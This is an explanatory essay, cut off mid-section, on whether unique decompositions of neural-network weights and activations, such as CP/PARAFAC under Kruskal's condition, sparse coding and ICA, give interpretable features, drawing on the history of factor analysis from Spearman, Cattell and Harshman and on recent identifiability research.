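# Does a unique decomposition of a neural network give interpretable features?

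## Unique decompositions and interpretable features

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. The network's weights, which training adjusts, and its activations, which it computes for each input, are numbers that mean little to a person who reads them one by one. Researchers therefore use a decomposition, which rewrites these numbers as a combination of simpler parts called factors, and try to describe each factor separately. They hope that a factor will correspond to something a person recognises, such as the edge of an object in an image or the topic of a text.

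With most decomposition methods, many different sets of factors reconstruct the same numbers equally well. In one set, the first factor might track speech and the second music. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that another set may blend speech and music across several factors and fit the data just as well. A researcher who labels the factors of the first set is therefore labelling an arbitrary result of the method. This is why researchers look for decompositions that have only one solution. Whether uniqueness is also a reason to think that the factors mean something is disputed.

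### Why a matrix has many decompositions

The outer product of two vectors a and b is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is a_i times b_j. This matrix has rank one, and every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices.

The 2×2 identity matrix is the outer product of (1, 0) with itself plus the outer product of (0, 1) with itself. It is also the outer product of (1, 1)/√2 with itself, which has ½ in every position, plus that of (1, −1)/√2 with itself, which has ½ on the diagonal and −½ off it. Any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors also gives the identity, so the matrix alone doesn't determine which pair to use.

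Every matrix of rank two or more can be factored in many ways. If M = ABᵀ, with the factors as the columns of A and B, then (AR)(R⁻¹Bᵀ) also equals M for any invertible matrix R. *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning* (Rabanser, Shchur and Günnemann, 2017) calls this the rotation problem and illustrates it with an example from psychology. In 1904, Charles Spearman proposed that two hidden abilities lie behind people's test scores: making sense of complex material, and storing and reproducing information. A table of scores, students by tests, should then be the product of a table of students by abilities and a table of abilities by tests. But R can mix the two abilities in any proportion without changing the scores, so the scores alone don't determine what the first number in a student's row of abilities measures.

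Extra constraints can remove the ambiguity. The singular value decomposition requires the factors to be perpendicular, which leaves only one decomposition of the diagonal matrix diag(2, 3). This does not help with the identity matrix, because both pairs above are already perpendicular. Domanov and De Lathauwer (2013) also note in *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* that applications do not always justify constraints like orthogonality. For example, Spearman's two abilities need not be perpendicular.

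### What a third index adds

A tensor, in the sense used here, is a table with three or more indices. Its rank-one building block is the outer product of three vectors, with entries a_i b_j c_k. The CP decomposition, also known as CANDECOMP or PARAFAC, writes a tensor as a sum of the fewest possible such terms:

T_ijk = Σ_r a_ir b_jr c_kr, with r running from 1 to R.

The vectors form the columns of three factor matrices A, B and C. Fixing the third index at k gives a slice of the tensor, the matrix A diag(c_k) Bᵀ, where c_k is the k-th row of C. Every slice is therefore a weighted sum of the same R rank-one matrices, with different weights. An alternative set of factors has to reproduce all the slices at once, which is much harder than reproducing one.

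Two slices are enough to show the effect. Let T1 be the identity and T2 be diag(2, 3). The pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds both, with weights 1 and 1 in the first slice and 2 and 3 in the second. The rotated pair, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, also rebuilds T1 but cannot rebuild T2. With weights p and q, its off-diagonal entries are (p − q)/2, which are zero only if p = q. The two diagonal entries are then equal, but those of T2 are 2 and 3.

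A short calculation rules out every other rival as well. If T1 = A D1 Bᵀ and T2 = A D2 Bᵀ, with D1 and D2 the diagonal matrices of weights, then

T2·T1⁻¹ = A (D2 D1⁻¹) A⁻¹.

The columns of A are thus eigenvectors of T2·T1⁻¹, and the eigenvalues are the ratios of the weights, here 2 and 3. Because the eigenvalues differ, each eigenvector is unique up to scale. Once A is known, T1 gives B. If T2 is 2I instead, the second slice is twice the first and adds no information about the factors. T2·T1⁻¹ is then also 2I, every nonzero vector is an eigenvector, and the rotation problem returns.

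Some decompositions are only partly unique. *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (Rhodes, 2009) proves that when some columns of C are proportional, the tensor still determines the space that the corresponding factors span, but not the individual factors. For instance, if the 3×3 slices are I and diag(2, 2, 5), the third factor is unique, while the other two can rotate freely in their shared plane.

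The eigenvector argument is old. *An efficient uniqueness theorem for overcomplete tensor decomposition* (2024) traces the uniqueness theorem behind it to Richard Harshman, who credited it to Robert Jennrich. Harshman took uniqueness as a sign that the factors were real.

### Kruskal's condition

The argument above needs A and B to have independent columns. In 1977 Joseph Kruskal, whose interest came from statistical models in psychometrics, proved a more general result. It rests on the k-rank of a matrix, which is the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. Ordinary rank asks only for some independent set of that size, so a single pair of proportional columns brings the k-rank down to one however large the rank is. Kruskal's theorem guarantees that a three-way CP decomposition with R terms is unique whenever

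k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2.

For the slices I and diag(2, 3), A and B are both the identity and have k-rank 2. The columns of C are (1, 2) and (1, 3), which are not proportional, so its k-rank is also 2. With R = 2 the condition is 6 ≥ 6, which holds. For the slices I and 2I, both columns of C are (1, 2), so its k-rank falls to 1, the left side is 5, and the condition fails. Domanov and De Lathauwer note that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient when there are only two or three terms, so this decomposition is not unique. With more terms, a decomposition can fail the condition and still be unique.

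Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, give the version of the theorem for N indices, which requires the k-ranks to sum to at least 2R + N − 1. With two indices, the sum would have to be at least 2R + 1, but two k-ranks can never sum to more than 2R. This may be why the theorem starts at N = 3.

A tensor decomposition can also be unique when it has more terms than the tensor has dimensions along each side. A 10×10 matrix never needs more than ten terms. For a 10×10×10 tensor, the version of Kruskal's condition for typical factors guarantees uniqueness for up to 14 terms (*Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, 2016). A stronger bound in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025) extends this to 34. This matters for neural networks because many researchers suspect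 that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

These larger counts hold "generically", meaning that the exceptions fill no volume in the space of possible factors, so factors drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one. The tie in the slices I and 2I is such an exception, since two random weight ratios almost never coincide. But a trained network is not a random draw, and training could well produce ties or near-ties. Even when an exact theorem guarantees unique factors, a near-tie can make them very sensitive to small changes in the slices. For example, if the second slice is diag(2, 2.001), the eigenvalues differ, so the factors are unique. Adding 0.0005 to each off-diagonal entry keeps the factors unique but turns them by 22.5 degrees.

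Checking for uniqueness also used to be hard, because verifying Kruskal's condition is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known. Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, proved uniqueness under a weaker requirement. For three indices, the requirement is that for every group of s ≥ 2 terms, the ordinary ranks of the group's columns in A, B and C sum to at least 2s + 2. Sivan (2026), in *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization*, showed that this requirement can be checked in polynomial time and gave a polynomial-time algorithm, in exact arithmetic, that finds the factors whenever it holds. So if a tensor is exactly a sum of terms that meet the requirement, one can now compute the factors and certify that there are no others.

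Real weights and data are seldom exact sums of few terms, so decomposing them is less straightforward. Tarasov and colleagues note that computing the smallest possible number of terms, R, is NP-hard, that users therefore choose R by rule of thumb, and that a best approximation for a given R may not exist.

### Identifiable, and relative to what

A factor is identifiable when the data, or the function a network computes, together with the stated assumptions determine it uniquely up to order and scale. Order is ambiguous because the terms of a sum can be rearranged, and scale is ambiguous because doubling a and halving b leaves their outer product unchanged. Neither ambiguity mixes factors, so neither hinders interpretation. A rotation can mix factors, so identifiability only up to rotation could hinder it.

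A factor is unique only within a model class, the set of candidate decompositions that the assumptions allow. For example, the 2×2 identity matrix has infinitely many decompositions into two rank-one terms. If all entries of the factors must be zero or positive, there is only one, built from (1, 0) and (0, 1), because neither term can cancel a positive off-diagonal entry in the other. This unique answer is informative if non-negativity is true of whatever produced the matrix. If someone added the constraint for convenience, the answer is still unique, but it reflects that choice.

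The tensor example also has a model class, although a less visible one, because its factors are unique only among decompositions with two terms. If three terms are allowed, the term built on (1, 0), which has weights 1 and 2 in the two slices, can be split in infinitely many ways. For example, it can be split into one piece with weights 1 and 0 and another with weights 0 and 2, or into pieces with weights 1 and 1 and weights 0 and 1. Using the fewest terms is a sensible rule, but it is an assumption about the network or the world and does not follow from the algebra.

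### Features, neurons and bilinear layers

A feature is a direction or component inside a network that someone proposes as a unit of explanation. Joshi and colleagues list several things that researchers have called features: single neurons, directions in activation space, entries in a learned dictionary of directions, and nodes in a circuit. Neurons were the natural first candidate, but many turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. No short description fits such a neuron, so researchers looked for better units, often by decomposition.

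For most network layers the CP decomposition does not apply directly, because each layer passes its sums through a nonlinear function that has no exact expression as a finite tensor. The bilinear layer is an exception. It multiplies two linear functions of its input x entry by entry and maps the products to the output:

y = P((Wx)⊙(Vx)),

where W, V and P are weight matrices and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose it as a replacement for the standard layer. In their language-modelling tests it did equally well for the same training time and slightly worse for the same amount of data.

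Multiplying out the brackets gives each output as a weighted sum of products of inputs:

y_k = Σ_ij B_kij x_i x_j, with B_kij = Σ_h P_kh W_hi V_hj.

The three-way tensor B fully describes the layer. The entry B_kij is the weight of the product of inputs i and j in output k, so the slice with k fixed describes output k. The sum over h already has the form of a CP decomposition, with one term for each hidden neuron.

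The two-slice example describes a small network layer. The slice I corresponds to the output x1² + x2², and the slice diag(2, 3) corresponds to the output 2x1² + 3x2². If the layer has only the first output, its two neurons might compute the squares of x1 and x2, or the squares of (x1 + x2)/√2 and (x1 − x2)/√2, since both pairs give the same output for every input. If the layer also has the second output, then among layers with two squaring neurons (W = V), only the one that squares x1 and x2 gives both outputs.

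If W and V may differ, layers with different weights can compute the same function. Since x1x2 equals x2x1, only the symmetric part of each slice affects the output, as Pearce and colleagues point out. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that two bilinear layers with different weights compute the same function whenever their symmetrised tensors agree. For example, suppose one neuron computes (x1 − x2)(x1 + x2) and the other (x1 − 2x2)(x1 + 2x2). Suitable weights in P combine these into exactly the outputs x1² + x2² and 2x1² + 3x2². The first slice of this layer's tensor is the identity plus an entry of ⅓ above the diagonal and −⅓ below it, and the contributions of these two entries cancel for every input. Kruskal's condition holds for this tensor, 6 ≥ 6, just as it held for the original one, so each layer has a unique CP decomposition,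 but their factors are different. A claim that a layer's factors are unique therefore needs to specify whether it concerns the tensor of the trained weights or the symmetrised tensor, which depends on the function alone.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers use "interpretable" for at least three properties of a feature, and a feature can have one without the others.

A feature is nameable when a person can describe its behaviour correctly and use the description to predict new cases. If the description is "fires on dates", the feature should be active on dates in texts nobody has looked at yet, and inactive elsewhere.

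A feature may also match a generating factor, which is a real cause of variation in the data, such as the position of an object in an image. Whether it matches depends on how the data was produced, and a feature can match a factor that nobody has a word for.

Finally, the network may use a feature, meaning that altering the feature changes the output in the way the explanation predicts. Showing this requires experiments on the network, not just observations of when the feature is active.

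Joshi and colleagues collect cases where one of these properties holds without another. Automated scoring methods test whether a written description predicts when a feature is active. They can give high scores even to random structure, so a feature may seem nameable without matching any cause. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can detect a concept in a layer even though the network's output does not depend on that concept. Conversely, adding a "steering" direction to the activations may reliably change what a language model writes even though the direction mixes several concepts.

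One of their examples concerns training methods that recover factors uniquely by comparing pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the data lack the variation needed to separate them. The method will still return a uniquely determined factor, but that factor will be neither sentiment nor topic.

Papers often seem to slip from one meaning to another. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The count depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes", and they present it as a potential gap, so it is a reason for caution but not a reliable measure of how common the problem is.

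Whether uniqueness makes features interpretable can therefore depend on what "interpretable" means. The unique factors of a bilinear layer's symmetrised tensor rebuild the layer's output exactly, which is some reason to think the network uses them. But exact reconstruction does not show what each factor should be called, or link the factors to whatever caused the data.

Researchers hold three views on what uniqueness implies about factors. Some treat unique factors as real, or come close to doing so. Borsoi and colleagues, for example, write that uniqueness guarantees "allow for a direct interpretation" of the factors. Joshi and colleagues argue that a factor must be unique to have a stable meaning, but that claims about what it means still need separate evidence. Others hold that no single decomposition is right and that researchers should choose whichever suits their purpose. This is close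 to the pragmatic approach of Neel Nanda and colleagues, who judge methods by their results on well-chosen tasks.

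## The view that unique factors are real factors

The view that unique factors are real comes from factor analysis, a method psychologists use to explain scores on many tests by a few hidden influences, called factors. A factor's loading on a test measures how strongly the factor affects the score. Rotating the factors gives infinitely many sets of loadings that fit the same scores equally well. Because of this rotation problem, psychologists need a further rule to choose one set. The closest they came to agreeing on a rule was simple structure, which chooses the factors so that each test has large loadings on only a few of them.

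Raymond Cattell (1944), in *"Parallel Proportional Profiles" and other Principles for Determining the Choice of Factors*, reviewed seven such rules, looking for the one most likely to find real psychological traits. He called parallel proportional profiles the most fundamental. He reasoned that a real influence should appear in many situations, whereas an artefact of the arithmetic only has to fit the table it came from. To tell the two apart, a second study has to change how strongly each influence acts, because giving the same tests to similar people again would produce a table that differs from the first only by sampling error. If the second study makes memory matter more, for example, all the loadings of a memory factor should rise in the same proportion, while those of a reasoning factor should change in some other proportion. Cattell wrote in 1955 that "no inorganic factor, a mere mathematical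 abstraction, would behave in this way" (quoted in Harshman, 1970, *Foundations of the PARAFAC Procedure*).

This is the two-slice argument, with studies in place of slices. Suppose two tests have the covariance table I in the first study and diag(2, 3) in the second. The diagonal holds each test's variance, and the other entries measure how far the two scores rise and fall together. From the first table alone, a researcher could infer two separate abilities, one for each test, or a general ability that raises both scores equally and a second factor that raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount. Both accounts fit the first table. Two separate abilities also explain the second table if the variance of one has doubled and that of the other has tripled. The general-ability account fails there, because it gives both tests the same variance as long as its two factors stay uncorrelated.

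Cattell could not make much practical use of the principle. Harshman and Lundy (1996), in *Uniqueness Proof for a Family of Models*, credit him and A. K. S. Cattell with the first proof, in 1955, that parallel profiles determine the axes, but his procedure worked only for uncorrelated factors. He also used correlations, which rescale every test to the same variance, so a factor's loadings no longer change in strict proportion. A study of rats varied food deprivation more in one group and water deprivation more in the other to try to recover hunger and thirst as factors. Cattell conceded that the solution was of questionable meaning, whereas simple structure gave easily recognisable drives.

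### Harshman's argument

Harshman turned Cattell's rule into a model. He distinguished descriptive factor analysis, used to summarize data conveniently, from explanatory factor analysis, used to find the influences that produced the data. Researchers who only want a summary can choose whichever rotation is convenient, and Harshman thought that Louis Thurstone, who objected to any search for unique factors, had only summaries in mind. An explanation also has consequences beyond the data. For example, psychologists could explain the same table of intelligence tests by a general ability plus specific skills, or by several correlated abilities. Both accounts fit the table equally well, but Harshman pointed out that they predict different patterns of lost ability after brain damage or under drugs.

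He also argued that replication does not prove that factors are real. If the real factors lack simple structure, rotating to simple structure will distort them in much the same way in every study, so the distorted factors will replicate.

Harshman's remedy was to build the change in proportions into the model. Occasions become a third index, alongside persons and measures, and each factor has a loading for each occasion. This is the CP decomposition, which he called PARAFAC, for "parallel factors". He expected parallel proportional changes "with real latent factors and only with real latent factors", and thought that finding factors this way "would directly give those factors explanatory plausibility".

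Harshman and Lundy (1994), in *PARAFAC*, call the mathematical core of this argument the intrinsic axis property. If the factors change in distinct ways from slice to slice, any other orientation of the axes fits the data worse. For example, suppose the data consist of two slices, I and diag(2, 3). If we rotate a pair of perpendicular axes by an angle θ and choose the best weights for each slice, the first slice fits perfectly at every angle, but the second has a squared error of ½ sin²(2θ). This error is zero at 0 degrees, rises to ½ at 45 degrees and returns to zero at 90 degrees, where the two factors have swapped places. A program that minimises the error therefore recovers the original axes without any rule about which axes to prefer.

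Harshman and Lundy contrast this with the singular value decomposition, whose restrictions they call "empirically implausible, or, at best, arbitrary". Simple structure adds its criterion after fitting. In PARAFAC the fit alone determines the axes, so the analyst doesn't choose a rotation. But with a near-tie such as I and diag(2, 2.001), rotating the axes hardly changes the error, so the fit determines them only weakly.

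Harshman and Lundy argue that the factors are real because coincidence is a poor explanation of such a pattern. They find it "hard to see how this three-way regularity could arise" without a common influence behind each axis. They concede that someone might one day find another explanation, but say this is true of every scientific claim. They attach three conditions to the inference, one of which is that the axes can pass a reliability test, such as reappearing in random halves of the data.

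### Tests on artificial and real data

Harshman first ran about 80 tests in which he made up the loadings, computed the exact scores they implied, and checked whether the program could recover the loadings from the scores. When he asked for the correct number of factors, and the factors changed in distinct ways, the program usually recovered them to within about 0.1%, even when they were correlated or lacked simple structure. In one test it found ten factors in an 8×8×8 array, more than any single slice could reveal. In another, with six factors and only two occasions, it was not close to a solution after 2,000 iterations.

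The program failed as the theory predicts. With a single occasion, or with factors that kept the same strength on every occasion, it gave different answers from different starting points. When three of four factors rose and fell together across occasions, it recovered only the fourth. These tests are good evidence that the method finds the right factors in data of the assumed form, but they cannot show whether real data have that form, because Harshman generated every data set from the model or, in a few later tests, from a modified version of it.

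He therefore turned to the phonetician Peter Ladefoged's published recordings of eleven speakers, each pronouncing eight vowels. For each vowel, the data gave the pitch of the voice (the fundamental frequency) and the frequencies of the first three formants, which are peaks in the sound spectrum that depend on the shape of the vocal tract. Phoneticians already described vowels by how open or closed they are, how far forward the tongue is, and how rounded the lips are. They had worked out these three dimensions by ear and from the position of the tongue and lips, but had not managed to define them in terms of the sound itself.

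Three factors fitted the data with an average error of perhaps 5%. Across the eight vowels, one factor fell and then rose, as the open–closed dimension does. Of the other two, one mostly rose and the other mostly fell, like rounding and tongue position. Harshman called the match "strong evidence" that both the phoneticians' dimensions and his factors were real.

The match is some evidence, since the phoneticians had reached their dimensions without factor analysis. But the evidence is weaker than Harshman suggested. He could not tell which of the two mirror-image factors was rounding and which was tongue position. The program had not fully converged when he stopped it, and with only the first four vowels, its solutions varied with the starting point.

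The method can separate the two mirror-image factors only if speakers use them in different proportions. In Harshman's final solution, the ratio between a speaker's loadings on these two factors stays within 3% of 1 for all eleven speakers. With so little variation, measurement error may have strongly affected where these two axes fell.

An experiment on hand movements is a better test, because the researchers varied one of the likely causes. Each hemisphere of the brain mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most right-handed people the left hemisphere does more of the verbal work and the right more of the spatial work. Hampson and Kimura filmed 24 right-handed students as they arranged small blocks. Some tasks were verbal, such as building crosswords, and others spatial, such as reconstructing a figure, but the physical work was much the same. For one minute of each task, Hampson counted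 how often each hand made each of 19 types of movement.

Harshman and Lundy reanalysed the counts from seven of the tasks as an array of movements by people by tasks, with separate rows for each hand. The program had no information about which rows belonged to which hand, but it returned one factor for each. The first loaded on active right-hand movements and was about equally strong in every task. Placing a block, for example, had a loading of 3.7 for the right hand and −0.1 for the left. The second loaded mainly on left-hand movements, with a strength of about 0.6 in the three verbal tasks and between 1.0 and 1.8 in the three spatial ones. Harshman and Lundy interpreted the two factors as the activity of the left and right hemispheres.

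They also forced the axes away from this position to see how else they might have interpreted the data. At 45 degrees, one factor set the total activity of both hands and the other set each hand's share. This alternative is of the same kind as the general ability in the example of the two tests. Harshman and Lundy judged it less intelligible and apparently inconsistent with much of what neuropsychologists knew.

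This is probably the best single case for the view, because the factors followed a change that the experimenters had made, but it has gaps. The experimenters changed the tasks and did not act on the hemispheres directly, so the interpretation relies on earlier knowledge of the brain. The second factor raised the share of variation explained from 47% to 56%. When Harshman and Lundy tested reliability by splitting the participants into halves two ways, the second factor reappeared in only one of the splits. They had also begun by subtracting each movement's average across tasks, a common step, but dropped it when the analysis became too complicated. So the fit determined the axes, but the analysts had chosen the form of the data.

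### The argument for neural networks

Writers on neural networks now make similar arguments. Part of the case that Borsoi and colleagues make for interpreting unique factors directly concerns tensors built from a network's derivatives, which extend the method beyond bilinear layers. Suppose that a network has one hidden layer and that its k-th output is

y_k = Σ_r c_kr σ(b_r·x),

where σ is a smooth nonlinear function and b_r holds the input weights of hidden neuron r. The table of second derivatives of y_k at the input x is

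Σ_r c_kr σ″(b_r·x) b_r b_rᵀ.

At every input, this table is a sum of the same rank-one matrices, with weights that depend on the input. The inputs correspond to Cattell's different studies, because changing the input raises or lowers each neuron's contribution. If the contributions change in sufficiently distinct ways, a stack of these tables has a unique CP decomposition, and its factors are the vectors b_r. Identifiability theorems for polynomial networks also show that a network's function can determine its weights.

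In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) focus on activations instead of weights, and connect them to causes in the world. They assume that many hidden variables generate the data, such as whether an image contains an elephant, and that only a few are active in any one image. This is close to the theory of atomic features, which treats activations as combinations of basic units. The network has fewer dimensions than there are variables, so it has to overlay them, which researchers call superposition.

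The argument has three steps. The first relies on identifiability theorems for networks trained to classify, which show that the combined map from hidden variables to activations is linear if it is invertible and the task depends on all the variables. Klindt and colleagues illustrated this by giving an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The sum of the first two activation vectors was close to the third, although adding the pictures pixel by pixel gives only a blurred mixture.

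The second step, sparse coding, is meant to solve the rotation problem that a linear map leaves. It looks for directions that can rebuild each activation vector using only a few of them at a time. Suppose two features lie along different directions in a plane and only one is active at a time. The data then fall on two lines. Axes along those lines describe each point with one active feature, while rotated axes need two for nearly every point. The same reasoning works for three features on three lines in the plane, so there can be more features than dimensions. Compressed sensing theory gives conditions under which the sparse solution is unique and recovers the original variables, apart from their order.

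Nobody knows the true variables, so the third step uses measures of interpretability as a stand-in. In one such measure, people see several words that rank high on a dimension and one that doesn't, and try to pick out the one that doesn't belong. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Murphy and colleagues in which precision on a test of this kind was 46% for dimensions from a singular value decomposition and 92% for sparse ones. This is good evidence that sparse dimensions are easier to name, but weaker evidence that they match the variables that generated the data, because people might also find a convenient regrouping of those variables easy to name.

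The second step also differs from Cattell's method because the fit does not determine the axes. In the plane example, the turned axes rebuild every point as exactly as the original ones, so only the preference for few active features determines the axes. In this respect sparse coding is closer to simple structure, which Harshman criticised in 1970 because it finds the real factors only if they have that structure. By 1994 he and Lundy viewed simple structure more favourably, at least where the pattern of near-zero loadings is clear.

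### What the argument assumes

Both versions of the argument require the data to have the assumed form. Harshman recognized this and illustrated it with examples. If inflation rises, it should affect every firm in proportion to that firm's sensitivity, so records of many firms over many months may well have the form that PARAFAC requires. But between two sessions of a personality test, one person may become more hostile while another becomes less so, and there is no reason for their scores to move in parallel. A single table of scores is not enough to distinguish these two cases.

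Some wrong assumptions still produce unique answers. When Harshman generated data from four factors and fitted a model with only three, the solution was, in his words, "unique, but (of course) incorrect". In another test he let two factors interact, so that their product also contributed to the scores. The standard model returned three unique factors, and a researcher who relied on uniqueness alone would report three influences instead of two. Comparing the columns could reveal the error, because the third factor's loadings were the products of the other two factors' loadings.

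The assumption is easiest to defend where independent knowledge supports it. In a dilute mixture of fluorescent substances, we know from physics that the light from each substance is proportional to the product of its concentration, its absorption at the incoming wavelength and its emission at the measured one, so the factors correspond to actual chemicals. Harshman and Lundy note that researchers in such fields take the existence of true factors for granted.

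For a bilinear layer, the form holds by construction, but this is only a fact about the layer's weights. Klindt and colleagues need a stronger assumption, about how the world produces the data. They call it "crucial" and "somewhat controversial", and offer an alternative in which the features are extracted from the data but need not generate the data. This alternative still requires the activations to preserve every feature, which Klindt and colleagues derive by assuming that training has reached the best possible solution.

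## The view that uniqueness is necessary but not enough

Harshman's tests showed that a model with a wrong assumption can still return a unique answer. Many researchers therefore think a factor must be unique to be worth interpreting, but look elsewhere for evidence of what it means. Joshi and colleagues hold this view today. It starts from the premise that a factor is unique only within a model class, which analysts choose.

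### One matrix with two unique decompositions

Suppose two tests each have a variance of 2, and the covariance between them is 1. Their covariance table M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

If the factors must be perpendicular, M has only one decomposition. Its directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with weights 3 and 1 when both vectors are scaled to length one. A psychologist would probably interpret the first direction as a general ability, which accounts for 3 of the 4 units of variance, and the second as a contrast that raises one score and lowers the other.

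Another rule, called triangular, requires the second factor to have no effect on the first test. It also gives only one answer apart from sign, the vectors (√2, 1/√2) and (0, √1.5). The outer product of the first vector with itself has rows (2, 1) and (1, ½), that of the second has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1.5), and the two matrices add up to M. Under this rule, the psychologist sees one ability that affects the first test twice as strongly as the second, and another that affects only the second test.

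Both answers are unique and rebuild M exactly, but they describe different abilities. Each also depends on a choice that has nothing to do with the people tested. If the psychologist lists the second test first, the triangular rule gives a shared ability that favours the second test. The perpendicular rule gives the same answer in either order, but its answer changes with the units. If the second test is marked out of 100 instead of 50, the leading direction, converted back to the old units, moves from (1, 1) to about (1, 1.65).

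The triangular rule would be informative if it reflected a fact about the tests, for example that the first is entirely oral and so cannot depend on handwriting.

Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, warned against choosing a model class because it gives a unique answer. They treated a model class as a set of possible structures, each consisting of hidden variables and their relations to the observed ones, which covers models in economics as well as factor analysis. They wrote that scientists should base the choice on prior knowledge and perhaps simplicity, "but not on the desire for identifiability".

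They also explained that data can count against an assumption only if the assumption rules out some distributions that would otherwise be possible. Neither rule for M does this, because every covariance table with no redundant test has one decomposition of each type. Even Cattell's two studies may not be enough to test the model. With two tests and two factors, any two such tables can be rebuilt from one shared pair of factors, so the model always fits perfectly. A third table can make the model fail. If the tables are I, diag(2, 3) and M, the first two fix the factors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). These factors can only produce tables with zeros off the diagonal, and M has ones there.

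### When uniqueness is informative

Harshman and Lundy, who defended the reality of PARAFAC factors, agreed that uniqueness in itself is "not necessarily empirically meaningful or informative". They proposed three conditions that make it more likely to point to real influences:

- Uniqueness should be well motivated, meaning that whatever fixes the axes should be a plausible trace of the processes that produced the data.
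- It should be testable, so that some data sets fail to determine the axes and a researcher can find out whether this has happened.
- It should be univocal, meaning that real influences are the only plausible explanation of why the axes fall where they do.

Principal components are perpendicular directions, each chosen to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible, as in the first decomposition of M. Harshman and Lundy reject both principal components and the singular value decomposition as poorly motivated. Principal components do little better on the other conditions. Every table has unique components unless two weights are equal, so almost no data set can fail the test of uniqueness. The position of the axes also has an obvious rival explanation, which is that it follows from the rule used to choose them.

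Harshman and Lundy's more favourable view of simple structure did not extend to Varimax, a popular computer method based on it. Varimax can reach a good score by running axes through clusters of similar tests, so a psychologist who includes many vocabulary tests may get a vocabulary factor because of that choice of tests.

They argue that PARAFAC meets all three conditions. Cattell's reasoning about proportional change motivates the model. Uniqueness can be tested because the program gives different answers from different starting points when the axes are not unique, and they recommend six random starts. But agreement between starts establishes uniqueness only within one sample, because random error can produce the distinct changes that fix the axes. So they also compare random halves of the data, or separate groups such as younger and older people.

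The claim that PARAFAC is univocal is the weakest of the three. Harshman and Lundy themselves note that PARAFAC merges factors that fail to vary distinctly in two of the three modes. In the hand-movement study, any influence that rose and fell with right-hemisphere activity across both people and tasks would have ended up in the same factor, which would be unique but still a mixture of influences.

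### Why recurrence does not settle the matter

Cattell argued in 1955 that if researchers keep finding the same factors with different tests, different populations and independent rotations, the factors must be real. But as Harshman's point about replication implies, a method whose rule does not suit the true structure will return the same distorted structure in every study. That recurrence is still evidence of something stable behind the data.

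The table M is a simple example. If the triangular factors are the true ones, every large study of these tests will give a table close to M, and principal components will return the general ability and the contrast each time. These are the true factors rotated by 30 degrees, and nobody can detect the rotation by repeating the study. Harshman suggested that even a rule seeking the "most complex structure" would probably give consistent results.

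Recurrence is still necessary. If the true structure is stable, a method that returns different factors each time cannot be recovering it reliably.

Changing the influences, as Cattell proposed, exposes the distortion. Suppose a second study doubles the variance of the shared ability, so the table has rows (4, 2) and (2, 2.5). The leading principal component moves from (1, 1) to about (1, 0.69), although each ability still affects the tests in the same proportions. Applying the two-slice calculation to both tables gives the eigenvectors (2, 1) and (0, 1), the true directions.

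But when the data are more complex than PARAFAC allows, the program can drift towards what Harshman and Lundy call degenerate solutions, in which two or more factors are strongly negatively correlated. It reliably reaches these solutions from different starting points, but they are generally impossible to interpret.

### Consistent and correct

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, draw the same distinction for neural networks. A network's representation, meaning the activations it assigns to each input, is statistically identifiable if every best solution of the training problem gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation and a small error. It is structurally identifiable if every best solution also matches a hidden component of the process that generated the data, again up to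 a simple transformation and a small error. In Harshman's terms, a method that always returns S′ has the first property, and a method that always returns S has both. (Systems theorists use the second term differently. *On Structural Identifiability* (1970) asks whether measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can determine its internal couplings.)

Statistical identifiability can follow from conditions on the network alone. Nelson and colleagues prove that if training fixes a network's outputs, and the layers after the representation do not stretch or shrink distances much, then the representation is nearly fixed, except for a possible rotation, reflection and shift. They then fix the rotation with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes along which the values are as statistically independent as possible.

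Two separately trained copies of the image classifier ResNet-18 had an average mismatch of 38% of the width of the representation after the units of one were reordered to match the other. Also allowing a rotation and a change of scale reduced the mismatch to 21%, so the copies had learned spaces that were more alike than their axes. ICA brought it to 31% without using information about how the copies corresponded. This is evidence that a rule for choosing axes can make them more consistent, but it does not show that the axes mean anything.

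Structural identifiability also requires assumptions about the world. Nelson and colleagues' theorem assumes that the hidden causes are independent and not normally distributed, that the network reconstructs its input perfectly, and that the process that turns causes into data roughly preserves distances. They illustrate the last assumption with a white square that slides across a black image. Each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so distances between positions match distances along the path of images. It is much harder to say whether photographs or sentences have this property.

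Researchers can train a network twice and check whether the results agree, even if they don't know the true causes, which they would need to check correctness. For this reason, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, treat agreement between runs as a prerequisite for recovering true concepts.

### How assumptions about concepts determine what can be recovered

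Squires and Ravikumar (2026) generalise the argument in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. They treat concepts as hidden variables that generate a network's activations. An explanation of the activations then specifies how often each combination of concepts occurs and how the concepts produce activations.

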